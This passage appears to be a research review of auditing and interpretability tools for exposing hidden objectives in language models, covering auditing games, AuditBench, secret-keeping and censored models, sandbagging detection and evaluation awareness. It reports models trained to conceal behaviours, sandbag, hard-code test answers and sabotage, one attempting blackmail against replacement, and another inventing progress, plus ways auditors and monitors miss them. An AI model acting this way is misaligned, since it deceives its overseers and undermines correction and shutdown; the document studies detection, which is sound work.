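A run counted as a win if the report showed that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. For example, the report could name the fictional Oxford study to which the training documents attributed the biases, or cite internal evidence that the model classed its own behaviour as a reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted its instructions until its grades agreed with theirs. They had also added a clause giving credit for internal evidence, which the 2025 grader had undervalued. Because of this clause and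 the change of investigator, we can't compare the new win rates directly with the old 13%.

This definition of a win is about what the model knows, which is not quite the same as its motive. A model could know that reward models favour chocolate but add it for some other reason. The researchers could rule that out here because they had trained the model themselves and tested it on new biases.

The result also depended on the layer. The researchers trained this NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers had used that later position in their main quantitative tests, so their usual choice would probably have missed the root cause. Investigators of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to guide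 them and might need to train several NLAs, which would be expensive.

The NLA might have made the connection between chocolate and reward models by itself, rather than reading it from the activations. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the fictional study. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, assuming those NLAs started from the same copy, because they would have had the same knowledge but didn't mention reward models when they received different activations.

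### What a 13% success rate is worth

A tool that fails in most runs can still be useful if auditors can run it many times and easily recognise a correct answer. Twenty independent runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one correct report if the success rate is 13%, and a 46% chance if it is 3%. An auditor still has to pick out the correct report, but a specific hypothesis is much easier to test than to think of. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model is trying to score well with reward models can tell the model about an invented bias and check whether it starts to exploit that bias. This test requires only black-box access.

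An investigation that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a hidden objective. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model is 50% likely to have a hidden objective. If investigations find a hidden objective 13% of the time when one exists and never raise false alarms, finding nothing lowers that probability only to about 47%. The game also can't show how often investigators raise false alarms, because there was always a hidden objective to find.

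Training data was still the better source when it was easy to search. Investigators with data from only the first stage of training, which contained the documents about the biases, often found them almost immediately, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. Those with data from every stage did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA did help them.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

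A test that uses one model with one objective is narrow. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, appear only when a relevant subject comes up.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behaviour, using a different method for each model. Two models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess to it. In each pair, both models learned from examples of discreet answers, and one was also penalised for confessing. The researchers found that before this step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts,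 and those trained on conversations to about 9%. With the penalties, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Ten guesses is generous, but the number was the same for every set of tools.

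| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The benchmark's March 2026 announcement gave the first figure as about 37%. In the three most successful sets, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the target's replies. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary conversation.

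The internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
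| Conversations | Examples and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

Even on the models where internal tools helped most, the best black-box tool did far better. It has the model continue raw text, and 86.6% of the investigations that used it on those models succeeded. But this advantage may also be partly an artefact, since these models had learned their behaviour from raw text. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool of either kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

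### When the evidence is there but the auditor misses it

Adding a tool sometimes made an investigation worse, even though the investigator could ignore the tool. To find out why, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without an investigator and checked whether its output contained useful evidence. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigations, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

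Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did. In other runs the tool distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time checking these confessions. Investigators that read Petri's summaries tested the model directly only about a third as often as investigators without the summaries.

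The investigator also sometimes saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote code that passed the tests for an impossible problem by hard-coding the expected results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator also misread evidence that didn't come from internal tools. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the hidden behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

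In two cases, tools greatly improved the investigator's success rate. In one, the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With conversation alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government that prompted it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The researchers had used this behaviour and five others while developing their tools, so the tools may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

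The other case was contextual optimism, in which a model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. No internal tool helped. But when the model had to write the user's turn, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. The internal tools may have failed because the SAE, the logit lens and the oracles read activations from 50 general questions, such as "What is your goal?" These questions are fairly close to AI regulation, but they give the model no reason to represent a user's employer.

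Part of the gap may arise because the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may need less help using their tools well.

People can also find evidence that an automated auditor's summaries miss. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind audit of five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The automated auditor, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was obscured by thousands of transcripts showing more general misbehaviour. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

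This audit included two harmless models, so it could also test for false alarms. The researcher gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur, and each actual saboteur over 97%. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, which made them much easier to catch than the models in AuditBench.

### Finding a behaviour and finding its cause

NLAs raised the success rate in the auditing game at least fourfold, while internal tools made little difference overall in AuditBench. One reason may be that AuditBench didn't include NLAs. Another may be that the investigator's task is different. In AuditBench it has to find out what a model does, which will show in the model's outputs given the right prompt, whereas in the auditing game it has to find out why a model does dozens of apparently unrelated things. The NLA helped the investigator find the cause but didn't significantly increase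 the number of odd behaviours it found.

Work on a public copy of the game's model fits this explanation. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder not to reveal its objective. When the original model wrote the user's turn, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model biases, and when it continued a description of "the assistant", 11.4% did. Neither technique worked on the copy. But an SAE trained only on general text had a feature that was active both when the copy exploited a bias and on the documents about the Oxford study.

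An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. In the original Llama it responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its label would not have looked suspicious. The researchers knew which behaviours to compare it with, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know this.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of versions of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, to make each version describe its own behaviour. An auditor with access to the weights can attach the adapter to another version of the same model and ask that version questions. In their tests on AuditBench, investigators with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or steers activations.

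With the adapter, the copy of the game's model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But it never reported the reason for them, which was that it was trying to please reward models. This may be because the adapter's training had rewarded descriptions of single behaviours.

### How far planted traits resemble natural ones

All these results come from traits that researchers deliberately planted, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues studied 33 such models. They found that this training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the changes can reveal what the training was about. A trait that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a trace, so internal tools may work better in these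 tests than they would on models without planted traits.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects how easily internal tools find a planted quirk. They used seven methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools still found the quirk much more easily in some of these models than in others.

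The researchers used the most realistic method when they worked the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training. Quirks planted this way were generally harder to reveal with oracles and steering than those planted by the other methods. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Oracles led an investigator to the quirk in 16.3% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The best results generally required a copy of the model from before the extra training, as they did when NLAs named secret words.

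These models have only about a billion weights, and a liking for Italian food is very different from a hidden objective. The results are still a good reason to doubt any tool that has succeeded only on models trained in one way. The AuditBench results also support this doubt, since internal tools helped auditors on one kind of model and hindered them on others.

Artificial training can also make internal tools look worse than they are. It may damage a model's general abilities as well as adding a trait, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that such damage can make the trait harder to read. They examined 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. Of eleven earlier projects that they reviewed, all had measured the planted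 behaviour, but by their count none had fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. (The AuditBench paper does include some checks for damage to instruction-following.)

Nobody knows which of these effects is larger in the auditing game or AuditBench. One way to reduce both is to imitate how a trait would arise in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a model organism acquires its trait in roughly the same way as a real model would, its internal representations should also be roughly the same as the real model's.

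The auditing game meets this condition only in part. A chatbot could well learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes in ordinary training, because that earns higher scores. But it would probably not have read a study that listed those mistakes and named them. The winning NLA descriptions used that name, and a model that had learned the same habits by trial and error might not have had the concept in its activations for an NLA to report.

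## Does internal access add anything once a model has been questioned well?

Auditors who find a hidden behaviour with an internal tool might also have found it by asking better questions. In AuditBench, for example, having the model continue raw text worked better on average than any internal tool. A fair test allows two investigators the same number of questions, gives only one of them the tool, and uses the difference in their results to measure what the tool adds. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates tools this way, by comparing the predictions of an AI agent that has the tool with those of an agent that doesn't.

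### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the mistake of crediting a tool that uses a model's internals with something that prompting alone would have revealed. In April 2026 they published a proof that there is an upper limit on how much such a tool can add.

Suppose someone has to predict a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. They already have a transcript D of other questions and answers, and the model's own explanation V. If W is the output of an internal tool, then

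gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W gives about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69 nats. If a tool provides 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

A tool can come very close to this limit. Suppose the transcript leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the tool always makes one of them 60% likely. The best guess is then right 60% of the time instead of 50%, and the tool has provided 0.0201 nats. But a tool can provide more information than this without making the best guess more accurate. If the transcript makes "yes" 80% likely and the tool moves that to either 70% or 90%, the best guess is "yes" in both cases, so its accuracy stays at 80%.

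The proof uses the same idea. The best strategy is always to guess the more likely answer, so new information can raise accuracy by at most the average change it makes to the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits that average change.

The limit applies to ideal predictors, which use everything in the transcript. Real investigators overlook things, as they did in AuditBench, so a tool might still help them even if it only points out clues already in the transcript.

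### 720 models with hidden rules

Zhong and colleagues measured the gain from internal access on 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Each version had learned a random rule for deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation involved a policy violation. Every input listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A rule with two facts might be to buy black cars that cost less than $50,000 and white ones that cost more.

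A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give reasons based on a false rule that used entirely different facts, and the rest learned to answer without explaining. An AI investigator then saw a model's answers to ten random inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others. Some investigators also received the model's explanations of the ten answers, which Zhong and colleagues obtained by prefilling the reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". Others received the output of one internal tool on the same ten inputs.

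| Information besides the ten answers | No explanations learned | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

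These are the investigators' accuracies, each with a margin of error of about two points. Asking the model worked best when it had learned to explain itself truthfully. When explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable gain.

The other tools failed mainly because they reflected the task more than the decision. A model has to process the car's colour whether or not it affects the answer, so detecting "colour" in the activations reveals little about the rule. When Zhong and colleagues used each tool's scores to separate facts in the rule from other facts, RelP and ordinary gradients reached an AUROC above 79%, while SAE scores did no better than chance. This may be partly because the SAEs were trained on Gemma before it had learned any of these rules.

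RelP helped investigators identify the relevant facts more than it helped them predict answers. For rules with four facts, it raised their score for naming the right facts from 34% to 57%, but their accuracy at predicting answers only from 57% to 61%. An investigator who knows that price matters still has to work out the price at which the answer changes, which may depend on the other facts.

With only three observed answers, RelP added about ten points for models that gave no explanations or false ones, but this advantage shrank as the number of answers rose towards 50. Internal access therefore partly substituted for asking more questions. An AI agent ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to improve on these methods, but beat RelP by only one or two points.

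The investigators had equal budgets but could not choose their ten inputs, which were random. An auditor would normally choose them, for instance by changing one fact at a time, and so find the relevant facts more efficiently. The 3 to 5 point gain from gradients may therefore overstate what they would add to good questioning. The investigators with internal tools also never saw the models' explanations, so the experiment shows which source was better but not how well the two would work together.

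### Models that keep secrets

A model that has learned to deny what it knows should be harder to question. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to do this. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but would not reveal those instructions. The third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it when asked.

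Small AI auditors had to guess a secret that a model had learned in training. In one test, an auditor saw a single ordinary exchange with the model, with or without the output of an internal tool. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raised the success rate in most cases. The same tools gave almost no help when researchers ran them on the original models, which had not been trained on the secret, so most of the useful information must have come from that training.

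In the other test, the prompts asked for the secret directly, and the models usually refused. Auditors who could prefill the answer with words such as "My secret is:", or have the model write the user's turn, found the coded instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. Internal tools helped less, because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations. Almost nothing revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it in English, but prefilling worked noticeably better when the prompt asked for it in another language.

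An auditor who can still talk to the model should therefore try prefilling first. Internal tools are more valuable to someone investigating a past conversation, who wants to find out what knowledge the model had at the time and can rerun the conversation to read the activations.

The training data also affected the comparison. In an earlier draft of the study, the models with a secret word were trained on little besides conversations related to that word, which made it unrealistically easy to find with internal tools. The researchers then removed this advantage by mixing in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations.

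*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying secrets that no researcher had planted. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly anyway, so they must have the information.

On 90 questions about such subjects, simple prompting again worked well. Two methods were to drop the chat format and have the model continue a text in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer, and to put 16 unrelated questions with true answers before the real question. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But having the model write the user's turn, which had been effective on two of the planted secrets, made the answers less honest.

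Fine-tuning the smaller of the two main models on examples of honesty about other subjects also raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts, from 26% to 73%. The examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them.

The researchers also compared ways of detecting false answers. They showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. A linear probe was about as accurate on the smaller model and less accurate on the larger one, but took less compute to run. They found no evidence that SAEs helped reveal the censored facts.

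### Models that underperform on purpose

Internal tools have had more success at detecting sandbagging. In experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, described in Bloom and Cooney's *White Box Control at UK AISI*, researchers told Llama models to do badly on tests. They compared a linear probe, trained on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, with a black-box monitor that read the chain of thought. On simple tasks with the 8B model, the probe performed very well, while the monitor struggled, especially on questions that were hard for the model.

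The researchers then gave the 70B model hacking challenges that required it to use software tools. The monitor's AUROC was only 74%, compared with 97% to 99% for the probe. There were only 17 sandbagging cases. With a threshold chosen on ordinary conversations, the probe caught 15 of them (88%) and raised false alarms on 2% of the other cases.

As Bloom and Cooney acknowledge, the monitor was at a disadvantage because it did not see the instruction to do badly. Attention heads could have carried traces of that instruction into the activations the probe read, so the probe may partly have been detecting the instruction instead of the sandbagging. Because the probe and the monitor may have had different information, this comparison doesn't establish how much the internal access itself added.

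UK AISI's *Why we're working on white box control* reports that both kinds of monitor got worse with the larger model and the harder task. Honest failures were more common on the hacking challenges, and some set off the probe, such as when the model had run out of good ideas and wrote code that was likely to be wrong. The probe also responded to mentions of a file that someone had "incorrectly redacted".

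Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave these methods a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team at the institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team, the investigators, had to identify the sandbaggers. The last two columns of the table give the investigators' probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the first team had done | Without training | With training |
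|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a much smaller model unless given a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to do badly only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but trained it to overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but trained it to switch languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

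In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but they could not train the models. They were right only about Oak, and they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Cedar had learned to match the smaller model's probabilities for each token, so it made the mistakes a weaker model would make. Prompts intended to bring out hidden ability improved some honest models more than they improved Cedar.

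The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tasks, and more consistently than in any other model. The investigators didn't trust this result enough to rely on it, partly because the probes also responded to double negatives that the first team had added to Baobab and Oak to cause false alarms. Cedar's activations therefore gave the investigators good evidence, but they had no reliable way to distinguish it from the misleading evidence about Baobab.

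In the second phase, the investigators could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct solution to a task and checked how much its score on that task improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which showed that it had been hiding its ability. The investigators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. Later tests showed that one example would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. In the end, the investigators classified two of the five models correctly.

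Fine-tuning on a single example restored the sandbaggers' full performance on the task it came from. But Baobab, an honest model, also gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so fine-tuning is better at measuring what a model can do than at showing that it was holding back. The training also has to use the right task, since training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that evaluators may be unable to provide a perfect example for open-ended tasks.

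Fine-tuning, the most useful technique in the game, requires more than ordinary black-box access, but its result is a test score, so no one had to understand the model's activations to use it. The researchers later tried SAEs, which had the same weakness as the probes. Some features in the sandbagging models looked suspicious, including one labelled as the assistant acknowledging that it might be wrong. But in the original Llama, which wasn't sandbagging, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, which an investigator could easily have mistaken for evidence of sandbagging.

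The final game had only one team of investigators and two sandbaggers, too few to calculate reliable success rates. The result may also understate how useful it is to read a model's chain of thought. These models had learned exactly when to fail, while a model that had to decide for itself might write down its reasons.

### Does steering reveal a bias or create one?

A tester who wants to know whether gender affects a model's decisions can change the word "male" to "female" in the input. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed the activations instead. In one of their four tasks, models rated the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers left gender out of the applications and computed

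h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where *v* is a vector that runs from masculine to feminine language and v̂ is the same direction with a length of 1. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender signal already in the activation, and λ sets the new one, from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine. The researchers then fitted a line to the model's ratings at different values of λ. The slope of the line measures the model's sensitivity to gender.

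The table compares this slope with two black-box tests. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative figure means the model gave women a lower probability of being a bad credit risk.

| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered first names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
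| Llama 3 8B adapted for finance | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Stating the applicant's gender barely changed Llama 3.1's ratings, but steering changed them a lot. Steering had either revealed a bias that the word "female" didn't trigger or created one by producing activations that no real application would. To test this, the researchers added first names to the applications without stating a gender. When they used names that belong almost entirely to one sex, ratings for male and female names differed by 4.26 points, most of the gap that steering had produced. Real applicants have names, so this bias could affect them.

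The results with names also show that a better black-box test could have found most of the bias. Steering still gave the researchers a reason to look for such a test, and for the finance model, steering and names showed bias in the same direction, while stated gender showed the opposite. Names are also an imperfect test because they suggest more than gender. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the ratings came from other facts, such as credit history. Adding names changed these shares by up to 0.07, while steering changed them by at most 0.01.

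The results on race are harder to interpret. Saul-7B, a legal model, had to convict or acquit imaginary defendants based on something they had said. Its conviction rate was 2.9 points higher for text in African American dialect than for equivalent text in mainstream English. Steering towards the Black end of a race vector produced a difference of 19.7 points, but a vector from another dataset produced only 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, though, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants. Developers may have trained the model not to discriminate when race is explicit without removing the effect of subtler cues, but the experiment didn't test this.

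Cyberey and colleagues see it as an advantage that their two vectors never gave opposite directions on this task, whereas the black-box tests did. But the vectors could agree and still not represent anything that happens with real inputs. The names provided an independent check for gender, but nothing similar supports the 19.7-point figure.

Steering shows how a model would respond if an activation changed in a certain way. To show that this affects applicants, a tester also has to find realistic inputs that cause such a change. Cyberey and colleagues set the strength of their steering using sentences full of gender stereotypes, and a loan application may never produce so strong a signal.

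### When each approach has the advantage

In Wang and colleagues' audits, the auditor had a limited number of turns and each use of an internal tool took two of them, so a tool was worth using only if it was more informative than two more good questions. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that were more likely to state their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Questioning therefore has the advantage when some prompt will get the model to state the answer, or when the tester can choose inputs that isolate the suspected cause.

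Internal tools work better than questioning when an investigator can ask only a few questions and the model's explanations are missing or false, as long as the tool tracks what affects the decision. Probes are also useful for checking many conversations with little compute, if someone can choose a threshold that works on new tasks. Fine-tuning a model on a task measures a hidden ability better than questioning the model or reading its activations. Steering is most useful when a concept such as gender can enter a text in too many ways to test one by one, because its results can suggest which inputs to try next.

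## What have internal readings added to the study of deployed models?

Researchers who audit a model organism can check their conclusions because someone planted the trait they are looking for. They can't check them this way when they study a model that a company is about to release, or one that has already done some harm. In 2026 Anthropic studied models in both of these situations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the Jacobian lens, both of which turn activations into words.

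### Tests that the model recognises

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in invented situations. The results are useful only if the model would act the same way in a real situation, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it is being tested, and developers can count these cases, but a model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

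Anthropic used an NLA to look for unstated awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's descriptions showed signs of it on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They also showed signs of it in 16% of tests of whether the model would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned a test there. The figure was under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

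To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader model read the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The grader counted a description that mentioned the "swebench task format", so part of the 26% may reflect recognition of a familiar type of problem, which is a weaker state than suspecting that someone is checking one's conduct.

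Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers made changes that should have raised or lowered its suspicion and checked whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real traffic. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, the measure flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% rate as a rough noise level. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never said that it was in a test.

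In six evaluations, the researchers then steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. In all six, steering towards the idea raised the measure and steering away lowered it. This is the least surprising of the results, since an NLA should mention testing when researchers have just inserted the idea.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. This check is more persuasive than steering because it changed only the prompts, whereas steering edits the activations directly.

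The Jacobian lens gave similar results on the same material. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* scored each activation by how strongly it favoured the words "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. The rewritten prompts lowered the average score on all eleven evaluations, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. A position the NLA had flagged as aware scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. The two methods work differently, so they are unlikely to share all their errors.

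### Why 26% is not a probability

None of these checks establishes that the model suspected a test exactly 26% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the measure as relative, meaning that it can indicate that one evaluation arouses more suspicion than another, but not how much suspicion there is. The result also depends heavily on an arbitrary rule, which counts a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of transcripts would count as aware. With 200 descriptions per transcript, the figure for the same model would be 70%.

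The NLA measure can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states outright. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. It puts the model in charge of a company's email, where the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 stated that this was a test more often than the NLA measure detected this awareness.

Sampling explains part of the gap. If the statement takes up 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 40% chance of including any of it. But the descriptions at tokens right next to such statements didn't mention a test either. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model has taken a scenario to be real.

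A simpler approach would be to stop the model and ask whether it is in an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this, or a linear probe, might also track the model's suspicion. They prefer an NLA to asking because asking can lead the model to look back over the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't drawn before, and because the model might lie. These are reasonable arguments for expecting an NLA to work better, but a direct comparison would be more convincing.

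### Taking the suspicion away

Evaluation awareness matters most if it changes what a model does. The Jacobian lens paper tested whether it does in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six versions of the blackmail scenario. While the model was still reading the emails, the lens ranked "fake" and "fictional" highly. The researchers collected 28 such words and word fragments, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations at every token across a range of layers. They ran each version 30 times with the change and 30 times without it.

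| | Unaltered model | With the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The unaltered model often began its reasoning by calling the situation a test of its ethics. The altered model treated the shutdown as a real threat, and in a few runs it decided that blackmail was its only option. The unaltered model made no blackmail attempts in 180 runs, which puts its rate below about 1.7% by the rule of three. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the 180 runs repeated six prompts and so are not independent tests. The altered model still refused in 93% of runs, usually arguing that blackmail is wrong.

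The researchers conclude that awareness of the test was one cause of the good behaviour and had hidden a willingness to do harm. But the intervention itself could have created some of that willingness. The list of 28 includes "hypoth", "fals", "experiment" and "testing", which a model might need whenever it reasons about whether a claim is true or what would follow from an action. Losing part of this ability could worsen the model's decisions regardless of whether it treats the emails as real. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would help to separate the two explanations. Making the scenario more realistic until the unaltered model stops calling it a test would also help, and requires no access to activations.

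The lens has also helped to interpret behaviour that looked suspicious. An automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored them and reported progress that it had made up. Judging by the transcript alone, this could be an attempt to protect Anthropic's reputation. But while the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The last word probably refers to prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model that reads it. The model seems to have left out the allegations because it had correctly judged them to be fake, though that doesn't excuse the progress it invented.

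### English questions, Russian answers

During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English at three in the morning, unable to sleep and drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. The model replied entirely in Russian.

A behavioural test was enough to rule out the word "vodka" as the obvious explanation for the Russian reply. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. The test did not show what else in the message could have prompted this.

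The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and they repeatedly suggested that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers then examined five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. A general tendency to mention foreign languages would not produce this pattern.

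The model appeared to be searching for the user's "real" language. The researchers suspected that it had learned to do this from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is the best of Anthropic's diagnoses, because the reading led to a specific prediction that anyone with the data could check. Removing the examples and retraining the model would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour. An engineer might have guessed the cause without an NLA, but it is not an obvious guess, and a training set is too large to search without some idea of what to look for.

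The NLA's evidence about when the idea first appeared is less secure. When an automated investigator read the same transcript with the Jacobian lens, it found nothing specifically Russian before "vodka". The investigator used a single layer and could see only lists of single words, so it may have missed what the NLA picked up, or the NLA may have been wrong. Either way, the faulty data supports the diagnosis.

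### A calculator that was wrong

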